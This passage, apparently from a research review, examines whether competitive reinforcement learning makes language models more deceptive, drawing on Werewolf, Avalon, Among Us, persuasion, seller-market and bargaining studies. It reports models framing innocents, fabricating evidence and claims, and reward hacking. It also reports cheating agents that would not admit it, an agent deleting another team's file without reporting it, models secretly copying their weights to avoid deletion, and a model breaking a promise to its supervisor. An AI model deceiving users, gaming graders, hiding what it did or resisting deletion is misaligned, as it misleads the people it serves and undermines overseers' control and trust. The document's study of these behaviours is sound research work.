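Hidden players changed how they deceived over the course of training. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled their speeches, knowing every player's role but not the training stage. The share of speeches containing a known falsehood fell from 13% to 8%, while the share accusing a player the speaker knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. This fits the incentives, since other players can check a false claim about an earlier vote but cannot check whether a player really finds someone suspicious.

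The fall in falsehoods may not reflect deception overall, because the figure leaves out Undercover, a game used in training. In Undercover, the hidden players have a slightly different secret word from everyone else. After 180 updates, half of their speeches described the other side's word as if it were their own. Near-copies of what opponents had said also rose from 2% to 45% of hidden players' speeches by update 120, then almost disappeared by update 240. In one game of Chameleon, the trained player repeated another player's clue and later repeated an accusation against an innocent player, whom the group voted out. This mimicry functions as deception, but it doesn't require a model of what the others believe.

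The hidden players' gains from reinforcement learning did not carry over to an opponent they had never met. Across all six games, their win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure comes from 360 games, enough to detect a gain even roughly as large as the one against Gemma. Imitation had earlier raised their win rate against Qwen3.8-27B from 26.7% to 37.5%. The majority side's win rate rose about equally against Gemma (44.4% to 61.1%) and Qwen3.8-27B (40.8% to 57.2%).

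He and colleagues suggest that the deception had adapted to the training opponent. This is plausible, but the test also favoured the villagers, who were the majority. The trained model controlled a whole team, so its villagers mostly had to persuade copies of themselves, whichever model played the werewolves, while its werewolves had to persuade the unfamiliar model. This advantage might shrink if a trained villager had to work with unfamiliar teammates.

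#### Misleading people outside the games

To test whether these habits spread beyond games, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of simulated conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. A judge model classified each of 290 conversations as truthful, a partial lie (concealing or equivocating) or an outright falsification.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
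|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

By the end of the longest run, outright falsification had fallen from 47% to 31% and partial lies had risen from 27% to 45%. The model misled people about as often as before, but in ways that were harder to catch. Something similar happened in the games, although the assistant had no opponent to beat in this test. No comparison model received as much reinforcement learning on a task without rivals, so the change could come from further training of any kind. GPT-6-Luna both played the person and judged the answers, so the results may partly reflect what it classifies as a lie.

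#### The self-play version

In the main run, the model never trained against an opponent that learned. Another run used self-play, with one model controlling both teams. After 40 updates, that model won 69% of the games it had trained on against Gemma, an opponent it had not played in training, and 43% of the held-out games. It collapsed near update 90, when its replies began running to the length limit. Restarting training did not help.

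The version closest to an arms race therefore broke down early. The figures on framing and falsehoods come from the run against Gemma, so they do not show whether deception escalates when both sides keep improving.

### Separate rewards for reading and influencing others

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained models in six hidden-role games and found that rewarding wins alone was unreliable. The model being trained held one seat, with fixed models in the others, and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. In Werewolf, average reward climbed to about 0.88 but ended around 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Other games showed little lasting improvement.

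In Avalon, a team of saboteurs plays against a good team that includes Merlin, who knows who the saboteurs are. If the good team completes its missions, a saboteur called the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model in a single role throughout training, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It also talked less as training went on, often just agreeing with the others until it had to name Merlin, so competition made it better at identifying a rival without making it a more active liar. Winning in this role depends mostly on one correct inference, so rewarding wins is almost the same as rewarding prediction directly.

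#### Reading hidden roles

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded models directly for working out hidden roles from partial records of games. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying players' teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%, and its accuracy at identifying the werewolves in Werewolf rose from 46% to 65%. Accuracy improved in all four repeats of the Werewolf training, by 15 to 36 percentage points.

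Training helped more when the model had more evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured its guesses about the werewolves with an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed werewolves and wrongly accused villagers. The untrained model's score fell from 0.42 after one day of discussion to 0.34 after three, while the trained model's rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

This is good evidence that training can improve prediction. It is weaker evidence of theory of mind, because a hidden role is a fact about a player, not a belief the player holds. A model could identify werewolves by behaviour-reading, using patterns in their votes and speeches.

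#### Changing how others vote

Zhang and colleagues needed a separate reward to train a model to influence other players in One Night Werewolf. In this game, a role called the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. They let the Minion choose an innocent target and rewarded it when other players voted for that target instead of the werewolf. Like Aitchison and colleagues' bonus, this rewards deception directly.

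The share of votes for the chosen target rose by 29 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B but only 2 for Qwen3-4B. The win rate of DeepSeek-7B's werewolf team rose by 48 points. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 7 to 26 points and wrote longer messages in all four repeats. DeepSeek-7B improved more with only a moderate increase in message length, so longer messages were not essential.

A test in Avalon measured influence more directly. The other players, also language models, voted on a proposed team before and after reading the trained model's message. Training raised the share of final votes that went as the model intended by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models. Because the test compared votes before and after the message, it shows that the message changed the other players' choices.

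#### Combining the rewards

Zhang and colleagues finally trained all the players on one side together with a combined reward:

R = λ₁R_read + λ₂R_influence + λ₃R_events − penalties

R_read is the accuracy of the players' guesses about hidden roles, and R_influence measures how much the players shifted others' decisions in the direction they intended. R_events covers useful events such as voting out an opponent, and the λ terms weight each part. Players are penalized for unreadable replies and for revealing private information that the rules forbid them to share.

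Win rates rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to about 70% in Avalon. Zhang and colleagues treat these figures as an independent check because winning was not part of the reward. The check is only partly independent, because villagers win by voting out werewolves, which the combined reward already encourages.

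The trained villagers also won between 72% and 96% of their nine-player games against each of nine models playing the werewolves. As in He and colleagues' test, one trained model controlled all the villagers. Without matching results for untrained villagers against the same opponents, it is unclear how much of this success came from training.

In a blinded evaluation of complete games, the villagers' average rating rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5 for overall value and from 1.35 to 2.25 for working out hidden roles. Ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, an increase that could be due to chance in the matched comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as invited human participants, but they also mention a possible overlap between their "scalable evaluator" and Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the opponents. This suggests that a model supplied some of the ratings. The ratings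 and the tests against nine opponents cover only villagers, so they do not show whether combined training produces better deceivers.

### Why the two studies disagree about rewarding wins

Rewarding wins was enough to improve play in He and colleagues' experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found it unreliable. Some of the difference is probably explained by the warm start that He and colleagues used, an initial stage of training by imitation that Zhang and colleagues don't describe. Imitation produced almost half of the total improvement on the games that He and colleagues trained on, and it reduced incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%.

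A model that rarely wins also gets little information from an outcome reward. If it wins 10% of its games, as the untrained villagers did in nine-player Werewolf, a group of eight games will contain no wins about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). At a 57% win rate, all eight games end the same way only about 1% of the time. But before imitation, Qwen3-4B already won a third of the games that He and colleagues trained it on, which is often enough to learn from. The warm start may have mattered more for making the discussion coherent, so that a good argument was more likely to affect the vote.

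The other players differed too. He and colleagues trained their model beside teammates that had received the same warm start, against one consistent opponent. Zhang and colleagues' model had ordinary pretrained models as teammates, which could waste its good moves. Different measurements also add to the gap. He and colleagues let the trained model play every seat on its team during testing, whereas Zhang and colleagues tracked the rewards of a single player, and one better villager among several poor ones may not change many results.

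Mixing roles may also have made the reward noisier. He and colleagues compared eight playthroughs of the same deal, so the model always had the same role. Zhang and colleagues moved the model between roles and compared playthroughs under "the same or comparable" conditions. If a group contained both easy and difficult roles, some of the model's apparent success would come from being assigned an easy one. The model improved steadily when its role was fixed as the Assassin, which fits this explanation, but results for the other fixed roles remained noisy, so mixing roles cannot be the whole problem. Running He and colleagues' training without the imitation stage would show how much that stage matters.

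### Crewmates that invent evidence

In an earlier experiment, rewarding wins also taught players little about identifying their opponents. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model on a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Rewards for winning and completing tasks made the crewmates more successful. But even when the model began with some ability to identify the impostor, it soon lost that ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

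Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals. For listening, they asked each crewmate after every message who the impostor was and trained it towards the correct answer. For speaking, they rewarded a crewmate according to how its message changed the others' beliefs:

reward = B(after) − B(before)

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If three crewmates assign 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards, B rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and the speaker's reward is 0.6. With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the additional gain came from listening.

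The trained crewmates accused suspects directly and gave evidence, but they sometimes made the evidence up. This could happen because a crewmate that correctly suspects Green earns the speaking reward for convincing the others, whether or not it saw Green leave the room with the body. The crewmates became better at identifying the impostor while also lying to their own side. Sarkar and colleagues do not report how often the crewmates lied, so it is unclear whether the two changes were closely linked.

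Impostors received the opposite speaking reward, which favoured messages that lowered the crewmates' belief in the true answer. They trained against earlier crewmates, and new crewmates then trained against these impostors. The impostors learned to imitate crewmates' speech and to accuse someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Untrained impostors did some of this too when they faced strong crewmates, so training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so the impostors' deception did not keep getting more effective.

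Competition also produced solutions that did not depend on reasoning about other players. In some runs, all the crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which worked almost perfectly until the impostor could adapt. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by preventing one crewmate from learning, so the others could not rely on a private convention. Judged by win rate alone, the silent crewmates would have seemed highly skilled at working out who the impostor was.

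### Self-play in two-player games

Two-player games make self-play easier to study because there are no teammates to coordinate with. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides and received a reward only at the end. Each role had its own baseline, the average reward for that role, because moving first or acting on different information can make one role easier. Without separate baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

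Results on Truth and Deception, one of the held-out games, seem at first to show that learning to bluff transfers. The table gives win rates against Gemini-2.0-Flash.

| Model | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|
| Base model, no game training | 49.6% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe | 79.9% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker | 81.6% |
| Trained on negotiation | 82.8% |
| Trained on all three | 84.0% |
| Instruction-following model, no game training | 75.5% |

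Training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no hidden information or bluffing, helped almost as much as training on Kuhn poker. A version of the model trained to follow instructions did nearly as well without this game training. Most of the gain probably came from general skills such as understanding the rules and giving valid answers. When the three specialists played each other at Truth and Deception, the poker specialist did worst, with a 45.4% win rate, so its experience of bluffing evidently gave it no advantage over the other two.

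In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The model improved on harder versions of all three types of game. They also argue that it learned "intent recognition", which they call a key part of theory of mind. In their Hanabi example, the model receives a hint about a card and considers whether its partner wants it to play that card. This is a guess about another player's purpose, but it comes from a cooperative game, so it doesn't show that competition teaches a model to make such guesses. The paper gives examples but no count, so it is also unclear whether the untrained model did this less often.

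Both studies found that training against a fixed opponent led to narrower learning. Liu and colleagues trained one model against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but it improved less on other tests than the model trained by self-play. The poker player that Yuan and colleagues trained against a fixed expert scored zero in every game other than Kuhn poker. Scores of exactly zero suggest that the model had stopped producing usable moves, a more basic failure than poor strategy.

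He and colleagues found the reverse. Training against Gemma was stable, but self-play collapsed. A lack of separate baselines cannot explain the collapse, because their self-play version calculated advantages separately for each team. Their games involved four to six players and longer discussions, so a model could drift into unhelpful language for many turns before the game's result corrected it. The comparison does not identify the cause, but success in two-player self-play is evidently a poor predictor of results in Werewolf.

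Researchers have continued to expand both kinds of training. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) created 26 more two-player games and reported better results on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general reasoning, but did not test deception or theory of mind. OMAR, another 2026 method, uses one model to play every role in a conversation, including in Werewolf.

Direct training on theory of mind has not produced a robust skill either. In a 2026 experiment described by He and colleagues, Sneheel Sarangi and Hanan Salam trained small models on false-belief tasks, where the model must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. The models improved on tasks like those they had practised, but not on tasks with a different structure. If practice on false-belief tasks does not teach a small model to reason about false beliefs in general, rewarding it for winning Werewolf is even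 less likely to, because a win gives no direct feedback about what anyone believed.

### Whether prediction and deception rose together

Between imitation training and update 180, He and colleagues' model got better at voting for hidden players and also framed innocent players more often. Both changes came from the same training run, but they appeared in different roles, and one may not have caused the other. After update 180, framing continued to rise, but hidden players' win rate against Gemma fell from 74.4% to 63.9%. Spies in Resistance sabotaged 60% of their missions, down from 98%. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, and the share that did so fell from 92% to 37%.

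Zhang and colleagues' work on reading hidden roles shows that prediction can also improve without any reward for deception. Influence seems to depend more on prediction. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B models playing villagers to plan how they would influence the other players, and the villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When the researchers also told them to work out the hidden roles, it rose to 34%. A villager who persuades others without knowing whom to suspect can help the werewolves.

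In He and colleagues' experiment, the ability to find hidden players carried over better than the ability to deceive. Votes to identify hidden players became more accurate in the held-out games in the main run and in nine of the ten smaller runs. The hidden players' success did not carry over to Qwen3.8-27B, although a preference for deception that is harder to check appeared outside the games.

Neither change is good evidence of a general theory of mind. He and colleagues labelled speeches in which a player reasoned about what someone else knew or intended, but only about six in eight of these labels were correct in a small sample they checked. They decided to report only large differences on this measure and reported none. The werewolves' false accusations depend on their own knowledge of who is innocent, but a werewolf could make the same accusation without considering what the villagers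 believe.

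## Language models trained to win over an audience

In hidden-role games, the players a model must deceive are also its rivals. Sellers and political candidates instead compete to be chosen by an audience, such as customers or voters, so predicting the audience usually matters more than predicting the rival. The audience may also be easier to mislead, since it isn't competing with the speaker and may have no particular reason to expect a lie. Ying and colleagues' bidders likewise had to win over a client.

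In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete to win over an audience. They argue that the models won more often but became less honest.

### Imitating winners and predicting the audience

El and Zou trained two open-weight models with 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. For each training item, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personas, who wrote their thoughts about both messages and chose between them.

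One training method, rejection fine-tuning, teaches the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. It minimises

L_RFT = −E[log π(m_w | a)]

where a is the source text, such as a product description, m_w is the winning message with its reasoning, and E is the average over training items. Reducing this loss makes the winning message more likely. The losing message plays no part, so the method is equivalent to an outcome reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no baseline.

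The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here tᵢ is what audience member i wrote about the messages m₁ and m₂, and the sum covers all 20 members. The weight given to this prediction is λ, which El and Zou set to 1. Comparing the two methods gives some idea of whether practice at predicting an audience makes a model more deceptive.

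### Small changes behind large percentages

El and Zou tested each trained model against its untrained version. Llama's sales pitches won 56.3% of choices after rejection fine-tuning and 55.9% after text feedback. Qwen's won 50.1% and 50.5%, so training it to sell made almost no difference. In the other two tasks, the trained models won between 52.4% and 57.5% of choices.

GPT-4o then judged whether each message was deceptive. For speeches and posts, "disinformation" meant a number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

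| Measure | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Sales misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
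| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57.1%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. Only the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 17 posts to 41 or 49 depending on the method, is clearly larger than chance would explain. In one of those posts, the model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Llama's social media disinformation fell under both methods. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which generally increased but are not forms of deception.

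In their abstract, El and Zou write that a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. Llama gained 6.3 points from rejection fine-tuning, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, they pair Llama's gain of 4.9 points with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run. The 6.3% is measured in percentage points above an even split, while the 14.0% is a relative change, equal to 0.3 percentage points.

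### Whether predicting the audience adds to deception

Text feedback produced more deception than rejection fine-tuning in three of the table's six rows, less in two and the same amount in one. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With that audience, text feedback produced more deception in four of the six comparisons, less in one and the same amount in one. Across both audiences, it produced more deception in seven comparisons and less in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

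The clearest difference is in Qwen's social media posts for the demographic audience. Disinformation appeared in 2.4% of them after rejection fine-tuning and 4.8% after text feedback, which also had the higher win rate (55.7% against 52.4%). We would expect this if a better grasp of the audience led to more effective deception. But El and Zou seem to have trained one model for each combination of method, task and audience. Their three "runs" repeat only GPT-4o's judgements, so they do not show how much results would vary if the training were repeated.

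It is also unclear how much a model learns about minds from text feedback. The loss does not include the persona of the audience member whose thoughts the model predicts, so the model can learn only which reactions are common, not how one person's beliefs lead to a particular choice. El and Zou do not report how accurate these predictions became. The method also adds 20 passages of text to each training example, and predicting any text about the messages might have had a similar effect. A control could test this by training the model on the same thoughts shuffled between products.

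Persuasion may not require much theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and Haber, 2026), a persuader had to take account of what a target knew and valued. OpenAI's o3 did very well when told these things but no better than chance when it had to find them out. It was still more persuasive than human persuaders when the targets were people. A model can evidently influence an audience with arguments that work on most people, without finding out what that audience believes.

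### Missing controls and simulated customers

El and Zou compare their trained models only with untrained ones. They report no control trained on losing messages or on messages picked at random, so some of the changes could come from fine-tuning a model on its own writing.

Choosing the winner from each pair of messages can at most about double the share that contain a false claim, by a simple calculation that is not in the paper. If a share p of messages contain one, at least one message in a pair does with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or roughly 2p, and this would be the share among winners if false claims always won. Qwen's social media disinformation started at 1.66%, so a model that exactly reproduced the mix of winning messages would reach at most 3.3%. The trained models reached 4.0% and 4.8%. Fine-tuning may have raised the rate above that of the winning messages, or the starting figure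 may be too low. The untrained Qwen scored 2.70% in the experiments with the demographic audience, even though its writing instructions did not mention the audience.

The simulated customers made deception easy because they saw only the two pitches, not the original product description, and could not later punish a seller whose product disappointed them. GPT-4o-mini played all of them, so they probably shared its preferences and blind spots. The personas are also odd. One printed example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication.

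Persuasion skills learned from one simulated audience can work on others. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained to persuade one Llama model also became better at persuading a Mistral model and a Qwen model. El and Zou tested this with people, who chose between sales pitches written by Llama before and after it was trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation.

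The reported p-value of 0.00016 overstates the evidence from this test, because El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent. About 19 people answered each of the 49 questions, and people often agree about which of two pitches is better. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the result would be about 1.8 standard errors above chance instead of 3.8. The test also measured preference, not whether anyone was misled. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would be deceptive, so deception probably explains little of the model's success with people.

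That rate depends on GPT-4o's judgments, and the question used for sales pitches was poorly suited to finding false claims. GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, not whether it matches the product description. El and Zou checked 20 messages for each measure by hand, and for misrepresentation they agreed with GPT-4o on 18. But GPT-4o found no deception in about 98% of all pitches. If it was wrong about 1 in 100 of those, the true number of deceptive pitches would be much higher, and a check of 20 messages is too small to rule this out.

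All the writing models had instructions to stay true to the source, but deception still increased. The experiment had no version without these instructions, so it cannot show whether they reduced deception.

### Persuasion training without a rival

El and Zou's models competed only in a limited sense. The same model wrote both messages, each without seeing the other, so it had no rival to predict. If deception also rises when a model has no competitor, rewarding influence may contribute more to deception than competition does.

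Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found that training language models to persuade made them fabricate more claims. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, with a fixed list of evidence and no opposing lawyer. In each three-turn game, the prosecutor tried to convince a juror, played by another model, and its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When jurors started at 10%, training Qwen3-4B increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Fabrication also increased in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

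The same model played the audience and counted the false claims, a weakness this study shares with Ying and colleagues' study. But the fixed evidence makes invented claims easier to identify than in a sales pitch, and the increase is far larger than any in El and Zou's results.

Wei and colleagues also asked the trained models whether their own fabricated claims were true. As training continued, the models became worse at recognising fabrications, even though the later ones were more obvious. Some of the deception was therefore functional, since training had rewarded false claims that the model itself judged to be true. Models taught to recognise fabrications almost perfectly still used misleading or coercive strategies about as often. Explaining which strategies were acceptable helped at first, but less as training continued. Sometimes a model noted in its reasoning that a strategy was prohibited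 and then used it anyway.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives a smaller estimate. Reward modelling, which favours replies that a trained model predicts will be persuasive, made chat models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Training a model with rewards that favour one side does not always make it lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose company would benefit from denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the agent answers a neutral question to confirm that it knows what the customer is owed. Training on rewards that favoured the company did not increase the rate of deception by more than noise. These customers could look up the company's policy and lose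 trust in the agent, whereas El and Zou's could do neither. That might explain the difference, but the tasks and rewards also differed in other ways.

### Sellers that respond to each other

Some simulated markets have more rivalry than El and Zou's training, although the sellers' weights stay fixed. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote product listings after seeing their rivals' listings. Fabrication was negligible when a seller's product was distinctive but rose sharply when several sellers offered the same products. This is more direct evidence that rivalry matters, because a seller with the same product as everyone else can stand out only by claiming more.

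The four language models acting as buyers in this market chose a listing with one invented feature over an otherwise identical honest one at least 80% of the time. Honesty instructions did little to stop the sellers from fabricating. When sellers were under pressure to win, 82% to 99% of the attributes they added were false without such an instruction, and 43% to 93% were false with one, across six wordings. Losing sales through a damaged reputation had almost no effect on its own. Fabrication fell when a note also told sellers whose rating had dropped to reconsider the possible cause, so they apparently had not connected lying with lost customers by themselves.

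*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten sellers repeatedly rewrote their tools' descriptions, knowing how often buyers had chosen each one. The sellers were instructed to get chosen more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool, so they knew which claims were true.

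Five models acted as sellers, and all made more claims over time. For four models, the final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, they averaged 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram. Its sellers copied the most popular descriptions until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly picked whichever came first. On Amazon, the share of buyers' questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, almost the same as if buyers had chosen at random. This is close to what Searcy and Nowicki expect when signals stop being useful. The sellers needed only to copy what had worked, without modeling what buyers believed.

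A one-sentence instruction to claim only what their tool returned reduced the Gemini sellers' exaggeration to a mild level. Yang and colleagues' sellers may have been harder to restrain because they saw only some of their product's true features, which left room to invent others, whereas Tang and colleagues' sellers saw a real example of their tool's output. The two studies also used different models. More capable models are not necessarily more or less honest. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), capability did not predict which of twelve models misled others. False claims were more likely when an agent was short of stock or had just received a misleading message.

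### When the audience is also the opponent

In bargaining, the audience a model tries to persuade is also its opponent. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer, as a seller, or as both through self-play, with profit as the reward. Each side had a private price limit, and another model rated from 0 to 4 how honest each side was about its limit.

Training only the buyer or only the seller moved prices in that agent's favour and made it less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers. When the researchers removed the written messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so the advantage had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller still got higher prices but closed far fewer deals, which suggests that it relied on aggressive offers and not necessarily on its lies.

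Self-play also made sellers less honest, and it reduced the total gains from trade because more negotiations ended without a deal. It did not make buyers more suspicious, and when neither side knew the other's limit, it made them slightly more trusting of sellers. An arms race should have made them less trusting.

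## Which training conditions make deception more likely

Models can deceive without a rival: in Wei and colleagues' study, models acting as prosecutors invented evidence with no opposing lawyer. Hidden-role games, sales contests and bargaining all give a model someone to beat, but rivalry is not necessarily the cause of any deception that follows. Models trained on ordinary work, such as writing code, allow a broader comparison.

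### Deception without rivals

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks often relies on an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. An agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by rewriting the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is deceptive if the agent presents the result as honest work, but not if it openly says it skipped the tests.

An outcome reward makes rewriting the tests more common if rewriting them passes the check more often than honest work does, just as it makes lying more common when lies help a player in the werewolf role win.

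For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

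The margins of error are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but chance cannot explain the gap between scores of 0.8% and 62.8%. Models from the same company also differed, with Google's ranging from 8.0% to 62.8%. But Gray Swan tested finished models, so its results do not show which part of their training led them to cheat.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that doesn't admit cheating may not be lying, since it may not recognise what it did as cheating. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspected training and alignment methods instead.

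Training experiments give more direct evidence. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on real training tasks went on to misbehave more widely. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes a similar effect in models trained only to imitate examples of cheating on low-stakes tasks. These models later cheated to win at chess, and some tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying their own weights.

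#### Learning what the grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. The researchers then calculated

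grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the grader prefers its opposite)

If the copies use the style in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while the model's response to other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one.

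Deception therefore does not require a rival. A reward that agents can earn by creating a false impression may be enough. The grader results also suggest that training without a rival can favour predicting another party, in this case the grader. Rivalry can still increase the pressure to deceive by making honest success rarer, as it did for Yang and colleagues' sellers of identical products.

### Seven conditions

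If the common cause of deception is that false impressions benefit the agent creating them, then training conditions that increase this benefit or make false impressions harder to detect should make deception more likely. The table applies this idea to seven conditions.

| Condition | Expected effect on deception | Expected effect on prediction of others | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some information is hidden | Makes deception possible | Gives agents more to predict | Strong that deception needs it, and good that it is not enough |
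| Reward depends on doing better than others | Increase, mainly in small groups | Unclear | Theory and evolved robots, with no direct test on language models |
| Others can check claims | Shift towards claims that nobody can check | Unclear | Moderate, but no experiment varied only this |
| Others remember past behaviour | Fewer obvious lies, more tailored ones | Increase for familiar opponents | Mixed |
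| One fixed opponent instead of many | Deception suited to that opponent | Narrower skill | Moderate for narrowness, weak for the amount of deception |
| A third party judges | Increase if the judge cannot check | Shift from the rival to the judge | Moderate |
| Reward for accurate reading instead of winning | Little direct pressure | Increase | Good for prediction, weak for deception |

Deception is more likely when an agent has hidden information, because a target that already knows the truth is hard to mislead. Bluffing in Kuhn poker fails against an opponent who has seen the bluffer's card. In Casey and colleagues' game of four rooms, deception collapsed in most models once everyone knew that one agent had inside information. In reward hacking, the hidden fact is how the agent passed the check. But hidden information and competition are not always enough, since Aitchison and colleagues'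 red soldiers had a secret role and still did not learn to deceive without a bonus.

**Relative reward.** Suppose a lie costs the liar 1 point and its target 3 points, and benefits nobody. An agent that receives its own score as its reward loses 1 point by lying. If its reward is instead its own score minus the average score of the other n − 1 agents, the lie changes its reward by

−1 + 3/(n − 1)

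The liar gains 2 in relative reward when there are two agents but loses about 0.67 when there are ten, because the harm to one target then hardly changes the average. Relative reward can therefore favour purely harmful deception, but mostly when there are few competitors.

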